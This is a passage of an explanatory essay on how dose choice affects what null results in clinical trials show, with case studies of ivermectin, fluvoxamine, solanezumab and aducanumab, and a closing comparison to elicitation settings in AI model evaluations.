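Before the trial, the team lists plausible curves based on pharmacology, similar drugs and earlier studies. In our example, it might list an Emax curve with an ED50 of 5 mg, another with an ED50 of 25 mg, and a straight line up to 160 mg. The team then works out the best weights for each curve. The table shows these weights, scaled so that the squares in each row add up to 1.

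| Candidate curve | Placebo | 10 mg | 40 mg | 160 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED50 of 5 mg | −0.83 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ED50 of 25 mg | −0.67 | −0.24 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Straight line | −0.41 | −0.33 | −0.10 | 0.84 |

If the effect levels off at a low dose, the best test is close to comparing placebo with all the other groups. If the effect keeps rising with dose, the best test mostly compares the top dose with all the other groups.

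The team calculates all three test statistics and uses the largest. This gives three chances of a false positive, so the threshold for significance must be higher. Three independent tests would need a threshold of 2.39 standard errors instead of 1.96, but these three use the same patients and their results tend to agree, so about 2.2 is enough. Power falls only from 81% to about 78%, a small loss for covering such different curves.

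If no test passes the threshold, the procedure stops, and the team reports that it found no relation between dose and response. If at least one passes, the team fits the curves to the data, picks the best one or averages them, and estimates a dose. On the true curve in our example, the smallest dose that produces an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 37.5 mg, which no patient took.

The European Medicines Agency and the FDA have endorsed the method for dose-finding trials. *Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod* describes a generalised version for yes-or-no outcomes, counts and the time until an event. A trial of eliapixant for pain caused by endometriosis used four candidate curves. *Efficacy and safety of eliapixant in endometriosis-associated pelvic pain* reports that 50 patients per group were expected to give about 90% power at a one-sided error rate of 10%, four times the 2.5%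 in our example. The higher error rate makes a false positive more likely, but it also makes a null result from a trial of a given size stronger evidence against the drug.

A significant result in standard MCP-Mod shows that the response depends on the dose, but it does not show which doses work, or necessarily that any of them does. Koenig and colleagues give the example of four equally spaced doses, including placebo, with straight-line weights of −0.67, −0.22, 0.22 and 0.67. If the lowest active dose harms patients, its negative weight makes the harm count as evidence of a rising trend, so the test can be significant although no dose beats placebo. Koenig and colleagues avoid this by forbidding negative weights for active doses, and they also add tests of individual doses. In simulated data from a pain trial with 400 patients, the middle dose had a p-value of 0.074 after the standard correction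 for three comparisons, but 0.031 with their method.

### What a flat result rules out

Suppose the average result is the same in every group. With 75 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval for each dose extends 0.32 standard deviations either side of zero, so the trial can't exclude a modest benefit. With about 190 per group, the upper limit is 0.2. If the drug's maximum effect is 0.5, an effect below 0.2 at 160 mg means the ED50 is above 240 mg. An equally precise null result at 10 mg would show only that the ED50 is above 15 mg.

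After the 10 mg trial, a supporter of the drug could reasonably say that 40 mg might work, but after the four-group trial they would have to argue that patients need far more than 160 mg. If patients can't tolerate more than 160 mg, the claim that the drug works at some usable dose is very hard to defend.

However, this argument uses only the 160 mg and placebo groups. The next table gives the power of three designs, each with 300 patients, for four possible drugs. Three of the drugs follow the Emax curve with a maximum effect of 0.5. The fourth has an effect of 0.25 at 10 mg and 0.5 at 40 mg, but none at 160 mg.

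| Design | ED50 2.5 mg | ED50 25 mg | ED50 250 mg | Peak at 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg and placebo | 93% | 24% | 4% | 58% |
| 160 mg and placebo | 99% | 96% | 39% | 2.5% |
| Four groups, trend test for an ED50 of 25 mg | 85% | 81% | 23% | 9% |

If the effect can only rise with the dose, the best way to find out whether the drug works is to give every treated patient the highest tolerable dose. Suppose the three ED50s are equally likely and that, before the trial, the drug had a 30% chance of working. A null result lowers that chance to 21% if the trial tested only 10 mg, to 14% if it had four groups, and to 9% if it tested only 160 mg. A null result across a wide range of doses is therefore stronger evidence against the drug than a null result at a single dose that may be too low, but weaker than one from an equally large trial that gave every treated patient the top dose.

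A curve that falls at high doses reverses the ranking. The 160 mg trial could then detect the benefit only by luck. The four-group trial has the necessary data, but a trend test designed for a rising curve will probably miss the benefit too, because it gives most weight to the dose that does nothing. A comparison of 40 mg with placebo would detect it 75% of the time, even after correction for three comparisons. A trend test with weights designed for a peak at 40 mg would detect it 95% of the time if those were the only weights used. Investigators who think the effect may fall at high doses should therefore include a falling curve among their candidate curves. In simulations by Koenig and colleagues, MCP-Mod lost considerable power when the true curve fell and every candidate rose, and ordinary dose-by-dose tests kept more of their power.

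Testing several doses also helps little if they are all too low. Doses between a sixteenth and a quarter of the ED50 produce only 6% to 20% of the maximum effect. Three doses in that range would probably all look ineffective, and adding more between them wouldn't change this. Doses that are too close together can also mislead investigators when the drug works. From 4 to 16 times the ED50, the effect rises only from 80% to 94% of the maximum, so investigators may find no difference between doses and conclude that the dose doesn't matter.

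Fitting a curve can't make up for testing a poor range of doses. FDA's *Fit for Purpose Integrated Review* (2022), an assessment of a Pfizer method for fitting Emax curves, includes the company's analyses of several badly designed studies. One tested five doses of a cholesterol drug, and the response was still rising almost in a straight line at the highest dose, which was 57 on the study's scale. The 90% interval for the ED50 ran from 25 to 1,183, and its upper end came largely from Pfizer's prior assumptions. Another study tested only 150 and 300 mg of a skin drug, both apparently on the plateau, and the interval ran from 0.4 to 100 mg. Pfizer wrote that "no method of analysis" could salvage such designs.

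### Raising the dose until patients respond

In many trials, doctors raise each patient's dose until the patient improves or has side effects. This method, called titration, resembles ordinary practice but can distort the relation between dose and effect.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients start on 10 mg. Sixty improve and stay on that dose. The other 40 move up to 40 mg, where 24 improve and stay. The last 16 move up to 160 mg, where four improve. If the investigators sort patients by final dose, the response rate is 100% at 10 and 40 mg and 25% at 160 mg. The drug seems less effective at 160 mg because only the patients who were hardest to treat reached that dose. ICH warns that simple analyses of such trials often produce a misleading curve that rises and then falls.

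Side effects can also mislead, because many appear soon after treatment starts, while patients are still on low doses, and fade as treatment continues. This makes the low doses look more harmful than they are. If every patient goes through the same series of increasing doses, hard-to-treat patients are no longer concentrated at the highest doses, but investigators still can't separate the effect of a higher dose from that of longer treatment.

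A titration trial with a randomised placebo group can show whether the treatment strategy works. If it finds no benefit, that is evidence against raising the dose as far as patients tolerate it. The result covers much of the usable dose range if patients reach high doses. In the NECTAR-HF trial of vagus nerve stimulation, however, most patients never reached the intended current. ICH considers titration useful mainly as an early step, to choose doses for a parallel trial.

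### How wide are the ranges in practice?

In *Meta-analyses of clinical dose response* (2014), Thomas, Roy and colleagues examined 33 Pfizer compounds tested in 76 studies. For the median compound, the highest dose was 16 times the lowest. Among 66 compounds that the FDA had approved since 2009, the median ratio was only 4, and 19 of the 66 had at most three groups, including placebo. They concluded that "dosing ranges are too narrow". In *Analysis of Clinical Dose–Response in Small-Molecule Drug Development* (2017), Thomas and Roy reported that most of the studies of approved drugs had focused on comparing a few doses with placebo.

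Another result suggests how wide a dose range should be. Thomas and colleagues compared each Pfizer compound's estimated ED50 with the value predicted for it. For 90% of the compounds, the estimate was between 0.14 and 7.4 times the prediction. To cover that interval, the highest dose would have to be about 53 times the lowest. A fourfold range centred on the prediction covers only half to twice the predicted ED50. The estimates were uncertain, so the predictions may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests, but a fourfold range still leaves little room for error in the prediction.

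Grieve (2011), in *Dose Selection in Drug Development*, describes an osteoarthritis programme that needed three attempts. The company first tested 80, 120 and 160 mg, which it had chosen from laboratory and animal data. All three doses beat placebo and none differed from the others. It then tested 40, 80 and 120 mg, with the same result. The third trial tested 2.5, 10 and 40 mg and was the first to find a dose that was no different from placebo. By then the company had covered a 64-fold range. Grieve suggests it would have been more efficient to run one exploratory study with all these doses and fewer patients in each group, followed by a large trial of the promising ones.

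The company could keep going because its first doses worked. If it had made an equally large mistake in the other direction and chosen doses that were too low, the first trial would have been null, and the company might not have run a second. Surveys of dose-ranging miss most such cases. Thomas and colleagues, for example, excluded Pfizer compounds that had not beaten placebo, so their results can't show how often a company abandoned a good drug after testing only low doses.

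The same gap affects the evidence on falling curves. In Pfizer's later collection of 199 compounds, only two had a falling curve that other data confirmed, and a statistical check flagged four more. Pfizer suspects that falling curves seem common because many studies test only doses on the plateau. If three doses are equally effective, the highest has only a one-in-three chance of producing the best average, so the curve will often appear to fall. This is a good explanation for many apparent falls, but nearly all the compounds in the collection had shown a benefit in at least one trial or won approval. A drug tested only at a high dose where its effect has disappeared will probably never enter such a collection.

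### Changing the doses during a trial

In an adaptive trial, investigators examine the results at planned points and may drop doses or add new ones, following rules written in advance. Grieve describes a Pfizer trial of a drug to prevent blood clots after knee replacement. The dose had to be high enough to prevent clots but low enough to avoid causing bleeding. Pfizer first predicted both risks at each dose from a laboratory measure of clotting and data on similar drugs.

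The trial began with five doses, from 0.1 to 2.5 mg a day, and a group on enoxaparin, the standard treatment. After every 147 patients with usable results, the team could drop doses that led to too many clots or too much bleeding. If it dropped low doses and bleeding was acceptable, it could add 4 and 10 mg. The trial covered a 100-fold dose range with 1,250 patients and identified a dose equivalent to enoxaparin. Pfizer estimated that a conventional trial would have needed 2,750 more patients, cost over $20 million more and taken a year longer. These savings depend on Pfizer's assumptions about a trial it never ran, but the wide dose range is a real advantage.

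Adaptation makes a final null result more informative if it moves patients towards doses with a better chance of working. In a fixed trial, patients assigned to a dose that is clearly too low stay on it until the end. But the team can adapt only if outcomes arrive quickly. Clots after surgery appear within days or weeks, but if the outcome is five-year survival, most patients will have joined before the first useful results arrive.

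### Cancer drugs

Cancer researchers traditionally raised the dose in small groups of patients until side effects became too severe, then used the highest tolerable dose in later trials. They expected a higher dose of chemotherapy to kill more of the tumour. In 1994, ICH accepted that doctors might start with a high dose when an inadequate first treatment could deprive a patient of the chance of a cure. It also warned that the highest tolerated dose is not always the best, since side effects may force patients to stop treatment that would have helped them.

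This approach works poorly for many newer cancer drugs because they block a specific molecule. Once a drug has blocked nearly all of its target, a higher dose may add only side effects. In its 2024 guidance on cancer drug dosage, the FDA recommended that companies compare several dosages in randomised trials before they seek approval. It does not expect these trials to be large enough to prove that one dosage is better than another.

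Such comparisons help to choose a tolerable dose, but a null result between two doses is weak evidence that they work equally well. Suppose tumours shrink in 40% of patients on the high dose and 30% on the low dose. A trial with 50 patients on each dose has only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference. A company that then picks the low dose accepts some risk of losing benefit in exchange for fewer side effects.

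Companies have often relied on comparisons of patients with different amounts of the drug in their blood. *A survey of new oncology drug approvals in the USA* found some analysis of this kind for 36 of 41 drugs approved between 2010 and 2015. These comparisons need no extra patients, but the blood levels are not assigned at random. If sicker patients clear a drug faster, patients with low levels will do worse even when a higher dose would not help. ICH therefore treats such findings mainly as ideas to test in randomised trials.

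### Is it worth the extra patients?

The statistician Naitee Ting objects to much of this approach. In *Risks in Finding Doses for a New Drug*, Ting (2026) recommends a small first trial that compares only the highest tolerated dose with placebo. The company stops if the drug fails and otherwise runs a second trial to look for lower doses that also work. The power calculations above support starting with the highest dose when the effect can only rise with the dose, since 160 mg was the best single choice for all three Emax curves. But if the effect may fall at high doses, the company needs to test at least one lower dose in the first trial before it gives up.

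Ting also opposes dose-response models, calling them "useless and misleading". Ting argues that teams come to believe their assumptions and choose too narrow a range around a supposed optimal dose. Ting adds that patients can take only the tablet strengths a company makes, so an estimated optimum of 17.6 mg is no use if the tablets contain 10 mg. That is fair, but a team can use a curve to choose between one tablet and two. The testing step of MCP-Mod also depends less on the model than Ting's criticism suggests. It uses only the group averages, and if no dose has any effect, wrong candidate curves do not raise the false-positive rate, though they can make the test miss a real effect. Ting and Thomas disagree about whether to fit curves, but both complain that the dose ranges are too narrow.

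The objection that testing several doses takes more patients and time is stronger. ICH claims that companies can usually study the dose with "no loss of time and minimal extra effort" if they plan for it from the start. That is optimistic, since the four-group trial in our example needs about 520 patients to do what a trial of 300 could do at the right single dose. But a company that tests 10 mg in 300 patients, finds nothing and then tests 160 mg in another 300 will have used 600. According to Ting, repeating a mid-sized trial can easily use up a year or more of a drug's patent life.

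Testing several doses is hardest in trials that count deaths or heart attacks, because these already need thousands of patients and years of follow-up. ICH suggests collecting less information on each patient, so that the same budget pays for more patients and more than one dose. Investigators can also choose the dose in stages. For a heart failure drug, they might first measure how much blood the heart pumps, then how far patients can exercise, and finally how long they live. ICH notes that the best dose may differ at each stage. MOXCON used the dose that had lowered norepinephrine most, which may have been a mistake for this reason.

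## When is "the dose was too low" a fair objection?

After a null result, supporters of a treatment often say that the dose was too low. With tirofiban they were probably right. But because of the Duhem–Quine problem they can say this after any failure, and if a higher dose fails too, they can ask for one that is higher still. Three questions help to separate a fair objection from an excuse:

- Did anyone raise the objection before seeing the result?
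- Is there evidence of low exposure apart from the null result itself?
- Does the objector name a higher dose and predict that it will work?

The timing of an objection matters because people who know the result can pick whichever explanation suits them. But a late objection can still be correct. The evidence that a larger bolus of tirofiban blocks platelets more completely would be just as good if nobody had mentioned it until after the TARGET trial. Independent evidence of low exposure therefore counts for more than timing. It can come from blood levels, scans or records of what patients received, as in the NECTAR-HF trial of vagus nerve stimulation.

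The objection that "a higher dose might work" is compatible with any result unless the objector names the dose. Naming one also gives investigators a useful next test. In the earlier example, one null result lowered the chance that the drug works from 30% to 19%, and a second at the same dose lowered it only to 18%. If the second test instead used a higher dose that had an 80% chance of being adequate, given that the drug works and the first dose was too low, a null result would lower the chance to about 6%.

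### Two COVID-19 drugs, each tested twice

ACTIV-6 is a US trial of existing drugs in people with mild or moderate COVID-19 who are not in hospital. Its investigators tested ivermectin and fluvoxamine at one dose and then at a higher one.

Ivermectin is a drug for parasitic infections that had shown possible activity in laboratory cells against the virus that causes COVID-19. *Ivermectin for Treatment of Mild-to-Moderate COVID-19 in the Outpatient Setting* (Naggie, 2022) describes the first test, which randomly assigned 1,591 people to placebo or to ivermectin at 400 micrograms per kilogram a day for three days. This test and other large outpatient trials of the same regimen found no clinical benefit. *In the Journals*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that some people refused to believe such results because they thought the dose was too low.

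The objection had some basis. Modelling and a small clinical study suggested that patients might need up to 600 micrograms per kilogram a day to reach drug levels that were active in the laboratory. The ACTIV-6 investigators began testing that dose in February 2022, before publishing their result for the lower dose.

*Effect of Higher-Dose Ivermectin for 6 Days vs Placebo* (Naggie, Boulware and colleagues, 2023) compares 602 people who received ivermectin with 604 who received placebo. The median daily dose was 498 micrograms per kilogram, compared with 343 in the first test, and treatment lasted six days instead of three, so people received nearly three times as much in total. Median time to recovery was 11 days in both groups. The recovery rate was 1.02 times as high with ivermectin as with placebo, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.92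 to 1.13. The investigators had planned for 80% power to detect a ratio of 1.2, which lies outside that interval.

Most people received less than 600 micrograms per kilogram, so a supporter could still object that the dose was too low. But Naggie and colleagues cite a smaller trial that gave the full 600 for seven days, measured the virus in patients' throats, and found no measurable antiviral activity. Anyone who now proposes 1,200 therefore needs new evidence that such a dose would act on the virus. Naggie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody established the right dose of ivermectin for COVID-19, because the animal and early human studies that would normally guide the choice were missing.

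Better evidence supported a higher dose of fluvoxamine, an antidepressant. An earlier trial had suggested that 100 mg twice a day reduced emergency visits or hospital admissions. The ACTIV-6 investigators started with 50 mg twice a day for ten days, and *Results from ACTIV-6* (McCarthy, 2022) notes the concern that patients might not tolerate 100 mg. CIDRAP's *Trial finds fluvoxamine doesn't speed COVID recovery* reports that, among the 1,288 people in this test, those on fluvoxamine recovered no faster than those on placebo. In *Study Finds No Benefit to Taking Fluvoxamine for COVID-19 Symptoms*, an announcement from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, Naggie said that 100 mg might still work and that a test of it was under way. This was a fair objection because it named a dose, rested on separate evidence and came before the higher-dose result.

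The objection was also wrong, at least about recovery. *Higher Dose Fluvoxamine and Time to Sustained Recovery* describes the second test, in 1,175 people. The median time to recovery was 10 days in both groups, and the recovery rate with fluvoxamine was 0.99 times the rate without it (interval 0.89 to 1.09).

The argument then moved from the dose to the outcome measured. *A systematic review and meta-analysis, investigating dose and time of fluvoxamine treatment* calls time to recovery a problematic measure. It instead cites the number of people who died or needed hospital, emergency or urgent care, which was 14 of 589 on the higher dose of fluvoxamine and 21 of 586 on placebo. Another review, *The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19*, concludes that the drug reduces deterioration and hospital admissions, especially at 200 mg or more a day.

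Changing the outcome after a failure is usually a bad sign, but it is more defensible here because the earlier positive trial had also counted emergency visits and hospital admissions. ACTIV-6 recorded too few of these events to show whether fluvoxamine reduces them. A trial would need about 3,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in ACTIV-6, which was 14 events versus 21. The higher-dose result is strong evidence that fluvoxamine does not speed recovery, but weak evidence about whether it keeps people out of hospital.

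### Solanezumab: too little, then perhaps too much

Solanezumab is an antibody that binds to single molecules of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. It does not bind to the plaques these molecules form. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* describes two trials of 400 mg every four weeks, each in about 1,000 patients. The first trial failed, but patients with mild disease seemed to benefit on cognitive tests. The investigators therefore changed the second trial's main outcome to cognition in patients with mild disease, but that trial failed too.

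A third trial enrolled 2,129 patients with mild disease. *New treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that those on solanezumab worsened 0.80 points less on a cognitive scale than those on placebo, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.10). After this result, investigators in a fourth trial, A4, suspected that 400 mg was too low.

The A4 trial tested whether solanezumab could slow decline in people who had raised brain amyloid but no cognitive impairment. Sperling, Donohue and colleagues raised the dose to 1,600 mg in 2017, after about 970 of the eventual 1,169 participants had enrolled (*Trial of Solanezumab in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*, 2023). They also extended the trial to 240 weeks so that participants would spend long enough on the higher dose.

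The investigators made both changes years before they saw A4's results, and they committed to a specific dose. Their evidence that exposure had been too low was weaker. In the third trial, 400 mg had already cut free soluble amyloid by about 90%. If binding follows the Emax curve, quadrupling the dose would raise that reduction only to about 97%. The higher dose would matter much only if the last few percentage points were important, as critics of the aprepitant trials argued about NK1 receptors, or if the antibody bound much less amyloid in the brain than the measurement suggested.

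Solanezumab still showed no cognitive benefit at the higher dose. Over 240 weeks, scores on a combined cognitive test fell by 1.43 points with solanezumab and 1.13 with placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.82 points in favour of placebo to 0.22 in favour of solanezumab. Sperling and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a benefit of 0.53 to 0.57 points, which the interval excludes. On brain scans, amyloid rose by 11.6 units with solanezumab and 19.3 with placebo, which is consistent with target engagement. But A4 did not test 1,600 mg alone, because some participants had spent up to three years on 400 mg first.

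Sperling and colleagues then conjectured the opposite, that 1,600 mg removed so much free amyloid that it impaired cognition, as seemed to happen with drugs that block amyloid production. Evidence from those drugs gives the idea some independent support. However, if 400 mg is too little and 1,600 mg is too much, solanezumab can work only at some dose in between, and the narrower that range is, the less likely it is that the drug works at all. One way to test the conjecture is to check whether the gap between the solanezumab and placebo groups widened after the dose increase.

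### Aducanumab: two trials that disagreed

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques. Its maker, Biogen, ran two trials with the same design, EMERGE in 1,638 patients with early Alzheimer's disease and ENGAGE in 1,647. Each compared a low dose, a high dose and placebo over 18 months. In March 2019, Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, the company announced that EMERGE had succeeded.

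*Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports results on an 18-point scale of dementia severity. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.69. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients worsened by 0.03 points more than those on placebo, with an interval from 0.26 points less to 0.33 points more.

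Biogen argued that ENGAGE's patients had received too little of the drug. About two-thirds of the patients in the two trials carried a gene variant called ApoE ε4. Biogen was concerned about brain swelling and bleeding in these carriers, so it at first limited those in the high-dose group to 6 mg per kilogram, compared with 10 for other patients. In July 2016, it began letting patients who had paused treatment because of swelling or bleeding resume and continue up to their full dose. In March 2017, it raised the carriers' target to 10 mg per kilogram. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE by then, so fewer of its patients could benefit from the changes. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

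Biogen also had brain scans from both trials showing that higher doses removed more amyloid. *Clinical trials of new drugs for Alzheimer disease* also describes an exploratory analysis in which ENGAGE patients who had received a high dose declined slowly, much like those in EMERGE.

Critics were not convinced. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*, a review of the drug's prospects in poorer countries, points out that neither dose helped in ENGAGE and that patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. It argues that the trials' conflicting results should lower confidence in the drug.

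Biogen made the dose changes two to three years before the results, because an earlier study had shown that the drug removed more amyloid at higher doses. But the difference between the trials in how many patients received full dosing is too small to explain the difference in results. Even if only patients on full dosing benefited, ENGAGE should have shown about 22/29 of EMERGE's benefit, or 0.30 points. That would be a gap of 0.09 points between the trials, but the observed gap was 0.42. Lower doses among the remaining ENGAGE patients might explain a little more of the gap.

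Chance is at least as good an explanation. If aducanumab had the same effect in both trials, their results would differ by 0.42 points or more about 5% of the time. Averaging the two results, with slightly more weight on the more precise one, gives a benefit of 0.18 points, less than the 0.5 Biogen had designed the trials to detect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 points in favour of the drug to 0.03 in favour of placebo.

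The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021. Biogen started another trial, ENVISION, but ended it in 2024 when the company abandoned the drug. Biogen's explanation implied that a trial would succeed if every patient had a target dose of 10 mg per kilogram from the start, and no completed trial has tested that prediction.

### Patients who take more are different

The exploratory analysis of ENGAGE selected patients by the dose they had received. To get many high doses, a patient had to tolerate the drug, avoid long pauses and stay in the trial. Patients who did all this might have declined slowly on placebo too.

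The Coronary Drug Project is the classic example of how badly such comparisons can mislead. It tested several drugs, including the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate, in men who had survived a heart attack. Before randomisation, the investigators gave every man placebo for two months and kept only those who took at least 80% of it. Curt Furberg's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, in the James Lind Library, summarises the 1980 analysis. After five years, 18.2% of the clofibrate group and 19.4% of the placebo group had died, a difference that was not statistically significant.

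The investigators then divided each group by how much of the treatment the men had taken.

| Group | Took at least 80% | Took less than 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% died | 24.6% died |
| Placebo | 15.1% died | 28.2% died |

The gap in death rates between men who took their pills reliably and men who didn't was even larger on placebo than on clofibrate, so we can't conclude from the clofibrate row that the drug saves lives if patients take enough of it. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial made little difference. Men who take their pills reliably may also look after themselves better in other ways, and men who are becoming seriously ill may stop taking them.

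A later aspirin trial showed the same pattern. Among patients who took their treatment reliably, 6.1% of those on aspirin and 5.1% of those on placebo died, compared with about 22% of the less reliable patients in each group.

More recent work suggests that statisticians can remove much of this bias if they have enough data. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalysed the 2,787 men on placebo using measurements from visits every four months. They gave more weight to men who kept taking their pills even though their health and habits made this unlikely, so that reliable and unreliable takers became more alike. In their first version of the analysis, in 2016, the difference in deaths fell from 10.9 to 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 7.0. In the 2018 version, which used a better measure of adherence, the difference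 was close to zero, but the interval ran from about −12 to 13 points. The 2016 estimate is more persuasive because the 2018 interval is too wide to exclude the original gap.

Murray and Hernán could check their method because placebo pills should not affect survival, so a correct estimate would be close to zero. Investigators estimating the effect of a full dose can run the same check on their placebo group. If patients who received many dummy infusions also did better, the benefit among patients who received many real ones may not be due to the treatment.

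#### Using the randomisation

If some people assigned to a treatment never receive it, investigators can sometimes use the randomisation to estimate its effect on those who do. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes a trial of vitamin A in 450 Indonesian villages, where the distribution system failed to reach 20% of the children who should have received the vitamin. Mortality was about 40% lower in the vitamin A group as a whole, but more than 70% lower among children who would take the vitamin if offered it.

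The following hypothetical round numbers reproduce those reductions. Suppose each group has 10,000 children, and 38 die in the vitamin A group and 64 in the control group. In the vitamin A group, 2,000 children got no vitamin and 28 of them died, which leaves 10 deaths among the 8,000 who got it. Because of the randomisation, the control group should also contain about 2,000 children whom the system would have missed, with about 28 deaths, which leaves about 36 among the other 8,000. The vitamin therefore reduced deaths from 36 to 10, or by 72%. Comparing the 8,000 children who got the vitamin with the whole control group would overstate the reduction, at 80%, because the missed children were at higher risk.

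This calculation assumes that being in the vitamin A group made no difference to children who never got the vitamin. It works best when people receive either the whole treatment or none of it. Most patients in ENGAGE received some aducanumab but less than the full dose, so Biogen could not have used this calculation without further assumptions.

### Deciding what the trial should estimate

Patients often depart from the planned treatment. Dodd and colleagues cite a review in which 98 of 100 trials in leading medical journals reported some deviation. Investigators therefore need to decide in advance whether to measure the effect of prescribing a dose or of taking it.

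In 2019, ICH published E9(R1), an addendum to its guideline on trial statistics, to make investigators state that choice. ICH asks them to define an estimand, an exact description of the effect they want to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatment, the patients, the outcome and how to summarise the difference between groups. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, which are events after treatment begins that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. For example, a patient may reduce the dose, stop the drug or start a different one.

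ICH describes five strategies for such events, and a null result counts against a different claim under each.

| Strategy | Effect that investigators estimate | What a null result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Assigning the drug, whatever patients then take | The regimen as patients use it |
| Hypothetical | The drug if nobody had cut the dose or stopped | The full dose, if the assumptions hold |
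| Composite | The drug on an outcome that counts stopping as failure | The drug as a treatment patients can both tolerate and benefit from |
| While on treatment | The drug up to the point where a patient stops | Benefit during the time patients take it |
| Principal stratum | The drug in patients who would tolerate the full dose | The full dose in those patients |

The vitamin A estimate of more than 70% is an example of the principal stratum strategy. The hypothetical strategy comes closest to what people mean when they say a drug would have worked if patients had taken enough. It is also one of the hardest to carry out, because investigators must estimate outcomes that never happened.

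None of these strategies can correct for a dose that was too low for everyone. If every patient takes 10 mg exactly as planned, there are no intercurrent events to handle, and the result still provides no evidence about 40 mg. In A4, by contrast, the investigators changed the planned treatment for everyone midway, so they had to make clear whether they were estimating the effect of 1,600 mg or of some years on 400 mg followed by some on 1,600 mg. Their main analysis estimated the second.

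Under ICH E9(R1), a sensitivity analysis estimates the same effect under different assumptions. In A4, about 30% of participants had no final cognitive score, so a sensitivity analysis might assume that these people declined faster than those who stayed. In the higher-dose ivermectin test, Naggie and colleagues repeated the main analysis with different prior assumptions, and the ratio stayed between 1.02 and 1.03. An analysis of only the patients who reached the full dose estimates a different effect. ICH calls this a supplementary analysis and gives it less weight.

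### What to register in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of the design, the reasons for choosing the dose, and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. It can settle much of the argument about dose in advance if the record covers five things.

- The reason for the dose, including the evidence for it and the doses that the team rejected.
- The exposure that will count as adequate, such as a minimum blood level in at least 80% of patients.
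- The smallest effect worth having. In A4, this was roughly a 30% slowing of decline.
- The sensitivity analyses, and the estimand that each of them addresses.
- The result that would end the programme.

Specifying the adequate exposure is particularly useful because it makes d, the probability that the dose was adequate, harder to change to suit the result. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working and experts think its dose has a 50% chance of being adequate. Before the trial, they agree to set d at 0.9 if patients reach the registered blood level and at 0.1 if they don't. If the trial has 90% power, a null result lowers the chance that the drug works to 8% if patients reached that level, but only to 28% if they didn't.

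The team can then register what it will do in each case. If patients reach the blood level and the confidence interval excludes the smallest worthwhile effect, the company stops. If patients fall short of the level, the company runs one more trial at a specified higher dose. The plan then allows for the "too low" objection but limits how often anyone can use it. Testers of AI models can register a token budget in a similar way.

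A plan can still change during a trial, and dated amendments made before the results are known are much less worrying than changes made afterward. The A4 investigators raised the dose mid-trial, and later changed how the main analysis handled time because the pandemic had delayed many visits. They made both changes before they knew which treatment had done better.

Registered reports go further by requiring researchers to submit their rationale, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the data sensibly. Reviewers can therefore challenge a weak dose while there is still time to change it, and ask for a positive control or a measure of exposure. The format spread mainly through psychology and neuroscience and is still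 unusual for large drug trials. Before they start, such trials usually need approval from an ethics committee, and often from a regulator and a funder, but none of these bodies guarantees that the results will be published.

### What registration can't fix

Registering a dose in advance does not make it adequate. ACTIV-6 had a public registration and a detailed analysis plan, but the dose-finding studies for ivermectin were still missing. Similarly, a brain stimulation team could register a dose of 2 mA on the grounds that earlier trials used it, then follow the plan perfectly. This would assure readers that the team had not changed its plan to suit the data, but it would not help them judge whether 2 mA was enough.

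Registration also binds only the people who sign it, so a critic who had no part in choosing the dose can still demand a higher one. Investigators can reduce this problem by asking the treatment's strongest supporters to name an adequate dose before the trial, or by testing a dose close to the highest safe one, as the RECOVERY investigators did with hydroxychloroquine.

Rules that a team writes in advance can be wrong too. The interim analysis that stopped EMERGE and ENGAGE was in their protocols from the start. It pooled the two trials and assumed that aducanumab would have a similar effect in both and the same effect in later patients as in earlier ones. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues concluded that neither assumption held. The second became doubtful in March 2017, when Biogen raised the target dose for most of the high-dose group, because later patients would then get more of the drug.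 Investigators who change the dose during a trial should revise the stopping rule at the same time, before they know the results.

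## What plays the part of dose in an AI evaluation?

Elicitation means drawing out what an AI model can do, and weak elicitation can make a capable model fail a test. It involves several settings:

- The token budget, a cap on text measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.
- The number of attempts, either one after another in the same run or in separate runs.
- The tools, such as a command line or a way to summarise earlier work when the text grows too long.
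- The feedback that the model gets after each attempt.
- Any further training before the test.
- The strength of any change that the testers make to the model's internal activity.

The dose analogy fits some of these settings better than others. A drug's dose is an amount of the thing being tested. In an AI evaluation, the thing being tested is the model, and the token budget only limits how many tokens it can use. A change inside the model comes closest to a real dose, since testers can add more or less of it. Further training fits worst, because it may create an ability instead of revealing one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critique of tests of self-knowledge in language models, warns that training may install a mechanism specific to the task.

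Some differences from drug trials also make the testers' job easier. A high setting harms no patient, so testers don't face a limit like the blood level that capped the hydroxychloroquine dose in RECOVERY. They can also restart the same model from the same state as often as they like. A single long run gives results for smaller budgets too, whereas a drug trial needs separate patients for each dose. Testers can note when the model first succeeded and count the run as a failure at any budget below that.

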